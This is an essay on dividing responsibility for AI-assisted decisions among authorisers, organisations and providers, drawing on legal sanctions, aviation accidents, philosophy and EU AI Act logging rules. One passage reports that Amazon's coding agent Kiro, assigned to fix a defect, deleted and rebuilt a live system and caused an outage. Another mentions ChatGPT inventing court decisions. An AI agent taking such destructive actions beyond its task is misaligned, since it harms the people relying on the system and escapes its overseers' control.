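A junior authoriser's duty, then, is limited to learning what she can about the system, reporting what seems wrong and not claiming to have judged a case when she has not. The duty is greater for people with more power. A consultant who chooses a diagnostic tool for her own clinic, or a manager who sets the number of cases per hour and also signs some of them, has much less excuse for approving cases in conditions that rule out judgement.

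### What lawyers, doctors and social workers answer for

Some professions already hold the signer personally responsible. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By presenting the filing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about an injury on a flight, the court held a lawyer responsible for a filing although he had done little more than sign it. Steven Schwartz had researched the filing with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had done none of the research, signed the filing without checking the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing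 inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but found that the lawyers had abandoned their responsibility to check the filing and then stood by the invented cases after the court had questioned them.

Later courts were harsher. In June 2025 the High Court in London referred a solicitor to his regulator after he relied on his client's AI-assisted legal research in a claim against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The next month, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One was a supervising partner who had not inserted the false citations himself. The judge did not sanction their firm, because it had taken reasonable precautions.

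Rule 11 holds lawyers responsible for reviewing what they file. A lawyer who inquires properly and still gets the law wrong has not broken the rule. In these cases, the filings themselves proved that the review was missing, because anyone who looked for the cited decisions would have found that they did not exist. The courts therefore did not need a log of how long LoDuca spent on the filing. A wrongly suspended benefit does not prove that the review was missing, because a careful caseworker could have approved the suspension on the evidence she had. The sanctions on lawyers therefore support personal responsibility for checks that are quick and decisive, but give less support for blaming someone whenever an approved recommendation turns out to be wrong.

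Clinicians answer for the record as well. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, requires them to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records of their work. A doctor can breach this duty even if the treatment was faultless. The Council also expects doctors to raise concerns when inadequate equipment or systems put patients at risk, which is close to van den Hoven's duty. Social Work England, which regulates social workers, requires them to document how they reach their decisions, and so to record their reasons.

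These rules suit people who can write freely in a patient's notes. A registered social worker whose approval screen has no box for reasons can often still write them in the main case file, and her regulator could fairly ask why she did not. The benefits caseworker may have no professional regulator, only an employer who designed the log and would also decide whether to discipline her over it.

American lawmakers also found purely personal responsibility too narrow. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a court could punish only the individual signer under Rule 11, not the firm, because the rule was meant to impress on signers a personal responsibility they could not delegate. A 1993 amendment kept the signer responsible but made the firm jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances.

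### Flight 447 and the moral crumple zone

The main objection to holding authorisers responsible is that they often take the blame for things they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system instead and leaves it looking faultless. This can happen by accident or by design.

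Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In normal operation, an Airbus computer overrides any movement of the controls that would stall the plane. When ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working and the plane lost its protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick and the plane climbed until it stalled, when he needed to lower the nose to recover.

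The plane's systems made this harder to see. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The controls also gave neither pilot a physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

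French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that blame is not distributed in the same way as control. Automation spread control of the flight among designers, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, but an American regulation has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Certification has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. Elish and Hwang's (2015) earlier history of autopilot and cruise control, *Praise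 the Machine! Punish the Human!*, also found that attention stayed on human responsibility while machines took over more of what humans did.

This evidence is limited because Elish writes about perceptions of blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability, and she works from a few famous accidents. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they visibly did something wrong and the public wants an explanation before anyone has investigated.

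A Paris appeal court eventually convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over Flight 447 in May 2026, calling them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, but the presiding judge said it had failed to consider the causal chain within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. A moral crumple zone need not be permanent, but here it took 17 years for a court to convict the companies. Searchers also needed two years to recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor. Without them, nobody could have reconstructed so closely what the pilots did and which alarms they heard.

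A bare log of an approval preserves roughly what a flight recorder would if it kept only the pilot's name and the moment he pulled the stick. Somebody investigating the benefits case would find the caseworker's name, but nothing about who designed the summary that omitted the warning or which manager set her workload. Even without any hostility towards her, they could conclude that she was the cause, because she is the only person in the evidence.

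An organisation may find it convenient to hold the person who authorised a decision responsible. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that a mandatory review step can give the organisation both a legal defence and a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which an engineer had assigned to fix a defect, instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. The permissions were a human mistake, but Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes had never covered changes made by an AI agent, and that gap was not the engineer's oversight.

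The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had reportedly been streaming a television show. The software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. As Htin recounts, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received probation. Elish's objection still applies if the driver was at fault, provided she was blamed out of proportion to the control she had.

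### Failing to record what the system cannot hold

A second objection concerns the record itself and rests on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The benefits caseworker could not have entered her reasons, her workload or the missing warning in a log with three fields, so nobody can blame her for leaving them out. This objection seems correct, and it also applies to the IPIC users who have no field for their reasons.

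Htin extends the idea from recording to reviewing. If a regulator requires a human to do something that humans cannot reliably do, it has in effect required a breach of duty, and the operator will be at fault simply for doing the job. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers can catch a system's errors, and the answer will vary between tasks. But where they cannot, a reviewer who signs is promising something impossible, and the person who demanded the signature is more responsible than the reviewer.

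The principle excuses the caseworker only for the missing entry. She may still have made the decision badly, for reasons unrelated to the log. She is also not limited to the fields on her screen. She might refuse to approve, tell someone about the problem, or write her own note.

### When an authoriser can refuse, escalate or keep a note

An authoriser can realistically refuse if the button for refusing works, they will not suffer for using it, and refusing does not cause serious harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues take their model from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Medsker and Virmani add that the system must enforce the authority to refuse, because a policy document cannot stop software from going ahead.

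European law also supports this view. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers disregard or override the output, and requires deploying organisations to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. However, for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, these duties apply only from 2 December 2027. Bauer also warns that outsiders can see whether an organisation has appointed and trained someone, but they can less easily tell whether that person could really override the system.

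The harm done by refusing also depends on what the caseworker is asked to approve. If she refuses to suspend a benefit, the claimant keeps his money while someone reviews the case. If her job were to approve new claims, refusing forty hurried recommendations would leave forty households waiting. Van den Hoven's argument that she should not approve what she cannot judge is much more convincing for suspensions than for new claims, where refusing can do as much damage as a careless approval.

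Escalating a concern takes less courage and is possible more often. A caseworker who cannot judge software can still notice that summaries keep omitting warnings, and can tell her manager. Rooksby recommends giving staff extra time for this, along with internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaint channels. She points out that few people spend their whole working day under pressure, so most can find a moment to think about how the system behaves. Escalating also creates some of the missing evidence, since a dated email about the workload records the conditions under which the caseworker was approving decisions.

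But somebody has to be able to act on the message. The Dutch officials told their managers and nothing changed, and border staff using Helios sent correction requests to a team that could no longer deal with them. Once a junior authoriser has clearly reported a fault to the people who could fix it, responsibility for leaving it in place passes largely to them. A demanding version of the personal view would then require her to resign. That may be right when she knows she is taking part in a grave injustice, but it is too much to expect of everyone with an overloaded queue and a family to support. A more compliant replacement would also probably approve the same cases.

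A private note works best for someone who makes a few important decisions. A doctor who overrides a diagnostic tool can spend two minutes writing down why. A caseworker with 400 approvals a month would need more than thirteen hours to do the same. If she keeps notes about named claimants at home, she may also be breaking the law, because in Britain it can be an offence to take personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. And a court may wonder whether she wrote the note to protect herself.

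She could avoid most of these problems by writing about her working conditions instead of the claimants. A note such as "forty cases an hour since Monday, refuse button not working, told my manager" takes seconds to write and identifies no claimant. If she sends it to a work address the same day, the date will be hard to fake later. The note would not show what she thought about any particular man's earnings, but it would support her if someone later asked why she had not looked more closely. Few employees would think to write one before anything had gone wrong, so the lack of a note is poor evidence that they were careless.

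### What remains of the personal view

The authoriser remains answerable for the decision. The claimant and a tribunal may properly ask the caseworker why she approved the suspension, and "the system recommended it and I had ninety seconds" is an answer, though it should lead them to question someone else next. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that recording a name gives answerability but not accountability, which also needs consequences such as correction or sanction. They want the named person to be senior enough for the name to mean something. The caseworker is not that senior, so naming only her would misapply their proposal.

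Having authorised a decision is not enough to make someone blameworthy. It is fair to blame her if she had the time, information and power to judge the case and did not bother, or if she signed a statement she knew to be false. It is also fair, to a lesser degree, if she knew she could not judge the case and kept quiet although she had a safe, working channel for saying so. In any of these situations, a missing field in the log is not her fault unless she helped to design the log.

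She may also have had a choice about what to do with information that she could not check. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed the car as stolen. The officers could be excused for believing the computer, but they had other ways of responding to a stolen car. Similarly, the caseworker may have had no way to know that the earnings belonged to someone else. If her screen let her write to the man before stopping his money, he can fairly ask her why she did not, though the agency would have to explain why the log has only three fields.

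## The case for holding the organisation responsible

If the claimant asks why nobody can tell what the caseworker saw, she cannot answer. The case for holding the organisation responsible starts from the decisions of other people at the agency, who accepted a log with three fields, set the number of cases per hour and decided that the system was ready to use. The case is stronger for the inadequate record than for the suspension, which the caseworker approved.

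### Who chose the log and who gains from the speed

The agency controls most of the conditions under which the caseworker makes her judgement. It decides what her screen displays, how long she can spend on a case without falling behind, and whether the "refuse" button works. It also gains from her speed. Suppose she used to spend fifteen minutes on each possible suspension and now spends ninety seconds, a pace of forty cases an hour. Over 50,000 approvals a year, the agency saves 11,250 hours of staff time, while she still works a full day for the same pay. It would be unfair for the agency to keep the whole saving while she is blamed for mistakes caused by hurrying, or the claimant is harmed by them.

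The argument also applies to a public agency, even though it makes no profit. Taxpayers gain from the savings and claimants gain from faster decisions, and a small charge on all of them is easier to bear than several weeks without money is for one claimant.

The agency is also the only party that can see a pattern across cases. Suppose ten caseworkers each correct one false earnings match a week. Each sees only an occasional error, but the agency's system makes hundreds a year. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, notes in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that a correction usually leaves no trace in the file, so an organisation may be unable to tell a reliable tool from one whose errors careful staff keep correcting. He wants organisations to log serious corrections as near misses and to measure how often staff restore missing context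 or reject the AI's text. He concludes that senior leaders must decide what staff keep, and that a frontline worker should not bear the institution's risk. This is an opinion piece without data, but no individual caseworker could do the counting he recommends.

### How an agency can be at fault when no manager is

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be at fault in its own right. Their argument draws partly on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers must decide whether the agency should launch its approval system. They agree to launch only if the software is accurate enough, the caseworkers have enough time to check it, and the log is good enough for handling complaints.

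| | Accurate enough? | Enough time? | Good enough log? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of technology | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Head of operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of legal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three managers would vote against launching. But if the agency's procedure is to vote on each condition separately, every condition passes two to one and the launch goes ahead. Suppose the log then proves inadequate, as the head of technology had said it was. The other two misjudged the log, perhaps on reasonable grounds, and can say they thought the launch was a mistake anyway. No individual is obviously to blame, although the agency launched a system that all three considered unfit.

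List and Pettit think it makes sense to hold an agent responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. An agency can meet these conditions. It chooses what to record about decisions that take away people's income, it can learn what goes wrong from its lawyers and complaint files, and it can pay for a different log. A small organisation that has to take a provider's software as supplied has less control, so the provider bears more of the responsibility.

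List and Pettit claim only that blaming individuals alone can leave some of the responsibility for a group's decision unassigned. They accept that people who design or carry out the group's decisions can be responsible as well, so their claim holds even if some person chose the voting procedure. A sceptic may still doubt that an agency has a mind, but the argument about records does not depend on that. An agency can fall below a reasonable standard because its procedures fit together badly, whether or not it can feel guilt.

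Pettit uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and company practice was to assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Captains had asked for an indicator light on the bridge, but managers dismissed the idea. The official inquiry criticised several crew members but found the company, from top to bottom, "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

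A prosecution of the company for manslaughter nevertheless collapsed in 1990, because English law required proof that a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was personally guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can now convict an organisation if the way its senior management ran its activities was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care. That offence concerns deaths and is far removed from benefit decisions, but the law has accepted that a fault can lie in how an organisation is run.

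### Fifty thousand private notes or one change to the software

The economic argument for holding the organisation responsible applies even when no one is at fault. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent such losses.

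Here the loss comes from being unable to establish how someone made a decision. Caseworkers could avoid it by writing a private note about every approval, or the agency could change the system. If staff approve 50,000 recommendations a year and each note takes two minutes, the notes take about 1,667 hours a year. Suppose that changing the system takes 400 hours once. The agency would recover that time in less than three months. Over five years, the notes would take more than 8,300 hours, while the change would take 400 hours plus some maintenance. The 400 hours are also less than 4% of the time the agency saves each year by using the AI.

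The comparison depends on how many recommendations a doctor approves. A doctor who approves 200 a year in her own clinic would spend less than seven hours a year on notes, so a change that took 400 hours to build would take sixty years to save that much time. She should write the notes, unless the provider can build the change once for all its customers.

The real costs are hard to estimate. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that, instead of doing the calculation itself, a court could ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The agency knows how many approvals it makes, how many people complain and what its contractor would charge to add a new field. The caseworker probably doesn't know any of this and couldn't order the change herself.

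The two methods produce different records, however. With 400 hours of work, the agency might get software that automatically saves the page as she saw it, when she opened and closed the case, how many cases were waiting and whether she had permission to refuse. Software cannot record her reasons unless she states them. If staff spend thirty seconds typing a short reason for each approval, that adds about 417 hours a year, and the total is still well below 1,667 hours. The agency could have the AI suggest a reason for her to accept, but then nobody would know whether that reason was what convinced her.

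Calabresi's argument therefore places the whole cost of recording the conditions in which a judgement was made on the agency, even a busy one. For recording the reasons behind the judgement, it supports a duty to give the person who made it a field and the time to fill it in, though only she can make the entry honest. The argument also allocates losses rather than blame, so an agency that pays because it could have prevented the problem cheaply may still have made a sensible decision given what it knew at the time.

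### Employers' liability and public records

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, the law already holds an employer liable for an employee's wrong if it is closely enough connected with the job, even if the employer was not at fault. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an internal auditor published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his employer's business. A caseworker who hurriedly approves a recommendation, by contrast, is doing what her employer asked, so the connection would be easy to prove.

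But vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a wrong. If the caseworker did everything a careful person could have done with the screen in front of her, she has committed no wrong, and the agency is not vicariously liable even though it supplied the screen. The claimant would have to argue that the agency itself was negligent, which is difficult in a benefits case. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, reported in 1989, the English Court of Appeal held that an official who had refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because he could appeal against the decision. An appeal can restore the money, but it doesn't compensate him for any harm he suffered while he was without it.

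Vicarious liability does not formally protect the employee either. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had injured his own father at work. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name, and British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The caseworker's protection from a similar claim therefore depends partly on others choosing not to sue.

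Public-records law can make an agency or its head responsible for the record itself. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires the head of each federal agency to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions and procedures. The records must contain the information needed to protect the rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's activities, which would include the man who lost his benefit. New Zealand's Public Records Act 2005 requires each public office to create and maintain full and accurate records, including records of work it contracts out, so hiring a company to run its approval system would not relieve an agency of this duty.

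These laws do not make an ordinary official responsible for designing the record. American law does make it a crime for an individual to destroy federal records wilfully, which is consistent with treating an official who deletes an entry differently from one whose form had no field for it. Britain's Public Records Act 1958 would help the claimant less, because it mainly covers selecting and safeguarding records that already exist. The American duty is hard to enforce, however. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover records that an official has wrongly removed.

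### What the EU AI Act requires organisations to log

The EU AI Act places its duties on organisations rather than on the staff who oversee AI systems. It defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A doctor who runs her own clinic can therefore be both deployer and authoriser. The benefits caseworker uses the system under the agency's authority, so she is not a deployer and has no duty to keep logs. The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors but not their employees.

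The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many of those used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. For most high-risk systems, the article does not list the events or mention the person who approves a result.

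Article 12 expressly requires a log of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must also contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. Providers of other systems might still need to log refusals, because a sudden rise in them could reveal a fault, but they would have to infer this requirement from the general purposes of logging.

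The verifiers appear in that log because *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Even the Act's strictest logging rule requires only the verifiers' names, not their reasons or how long each of them spent checking.

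Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can override its output, understand its limitations, interpret what it produces and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It makes only the provider responsible for this awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this does not match the causes of the bias. Psychological research finds that automation bias depends on motivation and organisation as well as design, and the deployer controls much of the organisation. A warning on the caseworker's screen might satisfy the provider's duty without giving her more time to read the file.

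The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The agency must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the risk is serious enough. "Support" could reasonably include time, since ninety seconds per case is too little even for a trained person. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no maximum workload.

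Both organisations must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider's duty is in Article 19, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and the deployer's is in Article 26. A man who challenges his suspension in the eighth month might find that the agency has deleted the log, although he could argue that six months was too short for decisions that people can challenge later. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* contrasts this with the technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years. That documentation describes how the system was supposed to work, and it can still exist more than nine years after the log of what the system did in his case has been deleted.

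The words "automatically generated" and "under their control" may create another gap. If the AI system sends its recommendation to a separate casework program and the caseworker approves it there, her approval may not be in the AI system's logs. The casework program may have its own log, but Articles 19 and 26 do not clearly require anyone to keep it.

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's site, gives the claimant a right to an explanation from the agency. The agency could describe the usual procedure from its manuals, but to explain what role the AI played in his case, it would need to know whether the caseworker examined the match or simply accepted it. A bare log does not contain that information.

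### Postponed dates and two draft standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

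The postponement did not cover Article 86. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* concludes that people have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, about sixteen months before anyone must keep the logs that could support one. That conclusion can be challenged because Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, to December 2027. An agency with an older system could also cite the exemption for existing systems. The claimant might have to go to court to find out whether he has this right yet.

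Technical standards may eventually fill in what Article 12 leaves out. If a system follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, public authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, and the European Commission explains that the burden is then on them to prove otherwise. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* found that no such standard had been listed by September 2026, and that the Commission's 32-word specification for the logging standard only referred the drafters back to Article 12.

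The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, appeared in May 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has clauses on events that reveal hazards, events for the provider's monitoring and events that help deployers monitor the system. Only the part on remote biometric identification has the heading "Natural persons involved in review".

The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is closer to the caseworker's problem. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. However, the headings on reviewers' independence and on documenting the review process again come under remote biometric identification. The drafts may still change, and a general clause could cover other reviewers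 without naming them in its heading. But if the final standards keep this arrangement, a provider of benefits software could probably claim the presumption of conformity even if its software kept no record of what the caseworker saw.

### What British guidance asks organisations to record

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, as Shoosmiths note, so the main rules come from data protection law. Its test of meaningful human involvement does not require a log. The law enforcement version of the test, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That version has been in force in its present form since 5 February 2026.

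The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 contains a single sentence on keeping a record of how the human was involved. The sentence uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" found elsewhere in the draft, and the draft does not list any fields for the record. But the criteria for meaningful involvement imply what a useful record would contain. An agency can use personnel files and a table of permissions to show that the caseworker had suitable training and the authority to change a decision. The record would need to show whether she reviewed this man's case before the suspension took effect and took account of the relevant data, because these things vary from case to case.

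If a decision relies even partly on health data or other specially protected information, the draft permits solely automated decision-making only on narrow grounds, such as the person's explicit consent or a legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest. An agency that assumed its caseworkers were reviewing disability claims, but failed the test, might discover that it had been making solely automated decisions without checking whether it was allowed to.

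In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggested that organisations should monitor reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The law might treat such decisions as solely automated. The ICO also said that reviewers needed authority to override the system and confidence that nobody would penalise them for doing so. Frequent agreement does not prove carelessness, since reviewers should often agree with a good system. But the organisation has the data to identify reviewers who routinely agree, and it can check a sample of their cases for carelessness.

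Many organisations still seem unsure whether their staff are really making the decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the ICO's finding that many employers regarded their recruitment software as decision support, although in practice humans were often not meaningfully involved. Participants at the ICO's round table on recruitment said that a key challenge was showing that human involvement was more than a token gesture. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

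Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives 2027 rather than 2026 as the likely year for the code to take effect. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, which they need not do with ordinary guidance. The code could expand the draft's single sentence about records into a list of what an organisation should be able to produce.

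### Many hands, public money and careless reviewers

Holding the organisation responsible can let everyone in it escape responsibility. In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. At the benefits agency, a purchasing officer may have chosen the cheapest log, an operations manager may have set the target of forty cases an hour, and a lawyer may have judged that a name and a time were enough to record. Each can blame the others, and the agency can apologise while all of them keep their jobs and work as before.

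Thompson did not think blaming the organisation solved the problem. He argued that officials remain personally responsible according to what they contributed and knew, and that they can be responsible for failing to correct a faulty structure. In a 2014 article he proposed making particular officials responsible in advance for the design of an organisation's procedures. Defenders of organisational responsibility can accept this. The agency would answer to the claimant and pay him, while a named senior manager would answer within the agency for the approval system and its records.

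British financial regulation already works in a similar way. Since 2016, banks have had to allocate responsibilities to named senior managers, and a regulator can penalise a manager if the bank broke a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The ICO is considering a milder measure for AI agents. In a call for evidence in October 2026, it suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

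Naming an owner in a register would not be enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes the same point about companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would show who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, when they must intervene, whom they can turn to and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The article also notes that many companies have a general record-keeping policy but cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

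Fines create another difficulty. When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay, and most of them had nothing to do with the software. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects one such fine, of €825 million on Uber, with automated decisions. When a regulator fines a public agency, taxpayers pay, or the agency has less to spend on the people it serves. John Edwards, the British Information Commissioner, gave this reason in June 2022 for relying more on reprimands and less on fines in the public sector. A benefits agency that lost money through a fine might employ fewer caseworkers, who would then have to hurry even more.

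This is a good objection to some fines, but a weaker one to compensation. The claimant has already lost the money, so the choice is between leaving the loss with him and spreading it across everyone who pays for the agency. A regulator can also order an agency to change its system, which costs money but spends it on fixing the fault. A reprimand protects the budget but gives the agency less reason to make the change.

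The remaining worry is that caseworkers will stop caring if the agency pays for their mistakes. English hospitals offer a partial answer. Since 1990 the National Health Service has paid for negligence by the hospital doctors it employs, but those doctors can still lose their licences. An agency could likewise compensate the claimant while still requiring the caseworker to explain her decision and disciplining her if she approved cases without reading them.

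The agency would need to know how she worked to discipline her fairly, though, and a bare log does not show that. Liability gives the agency a reason to collect better evidence, provided that doing so is the cheapest way to reduce what it pays.

Holding an agency responsible for inadequate records may not lead it to improve them. Instead of spending 400 hours on recording the conditions in which caseworkers make their judgements, it could spend an afternoon adding a box that reads "I have reviewed this case in full". Every caseworker would tick it, and the agency would have 50,000 signed statements a year to produce in its defence. A court that accepted them at face value would encourage other agencies to do the same. The court should first ask whether a caseworker handling forty cases an hour could have ticked the box truthfully.

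## The case for dividing responsibility by control

A caseworker who ticks "I have reviewed this case in full" after a glance has made a false statement and is partly to blame for it. But the agency wrote the statement and set the pace of forty cases an hour, and the provider may have sold the agency software that could store little more than a tick. The argument for dividing responsibility is that each should answer for the part of the record it controlled, because none of the three could have produced a good record alone.

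### What each party controls

The provider controls what the system can record, including whether it can save the page as the authoriser saw it, log when she opened and closed it, and store her reasons. The deploying organisation controls working conditions and the system's configuration, including which features it switches on and how long it keeps the records. The authoriser controls whether she enters honest reasons and reports defects she knows about.

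Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose a legal version of this division, which would make each party liable in proportion to how far it could influence what happened. Under liability law, a party is usually either liable or not, although with complex technology many parties have some control and none has all of it. The paper also distinguishes a duty to signal a problem from a duty to solve it. An engineer who spots an environmental risk in a production process must tell the people who can act on it, but need not remove it herself. The caseworker is in the same position when she notices that summaries omit warnings.

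A duty can be unfair even if it concerns something the person partly controls. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a duty attached to someone's role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to record reasons for every approval is clear and suits the caseworker's job. But spending thirty of her ninety seconds per case on typing a reason would force her to read less or miss her target. Until the agency gives her more time, it is responsible for most of the missing reasons.

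Providers often describe their products as leaving the decision to someone else. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) discusses a recruitment tool whose stated intended use both promoted human oversight and passed responsibility to the recruiters. The paper argues that a provider whose tool supplies the information for a decision keeps part of the responsibility for the outcome. It suggests that the statement should instead specify which aspects of the process the provider accepts responsibility for. The benefits provider could promise that every warning in the full output also appears in the summary, and leave the agency responsible for giving staff time to read the summary.

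Dividing responsibility by control is harder if nobody fully controls the AI system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that AI can break the link between control and responsibility when it makes and carries out decisions without human intervention. This seriously complicates assigning responsibility for what the AI does, but it matters much less for the record of a human approval, because a log is ordinary software and somebody chose its fields.

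### Whose gap is it?

Suppose the claimant's lawyer asks for a copy of the summary the caseworker saw, and no copy exists. If the agency switched off a feature that would have saved one, or deleted the copies while complaints were still arriving, the agency is responsible. If the software could not save the summary and the agency never asked whether it could, the provider and the agency share the responsibility. If the provider assured the agency that the feature worked when it did not, nearly all of the responsibility is the provider's.

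The caseworker is not responsible for any of these failures. She becomes responsible for the record once she has a working box for reasons and enough time to use it. If she then pastes "evidence checked" into 400 approvals without checking the evidence, she is responsible for 400 false entries, even if every decision was right. She is also partly responsible for a fault if she knew about it and could safely have reported it but didn't.

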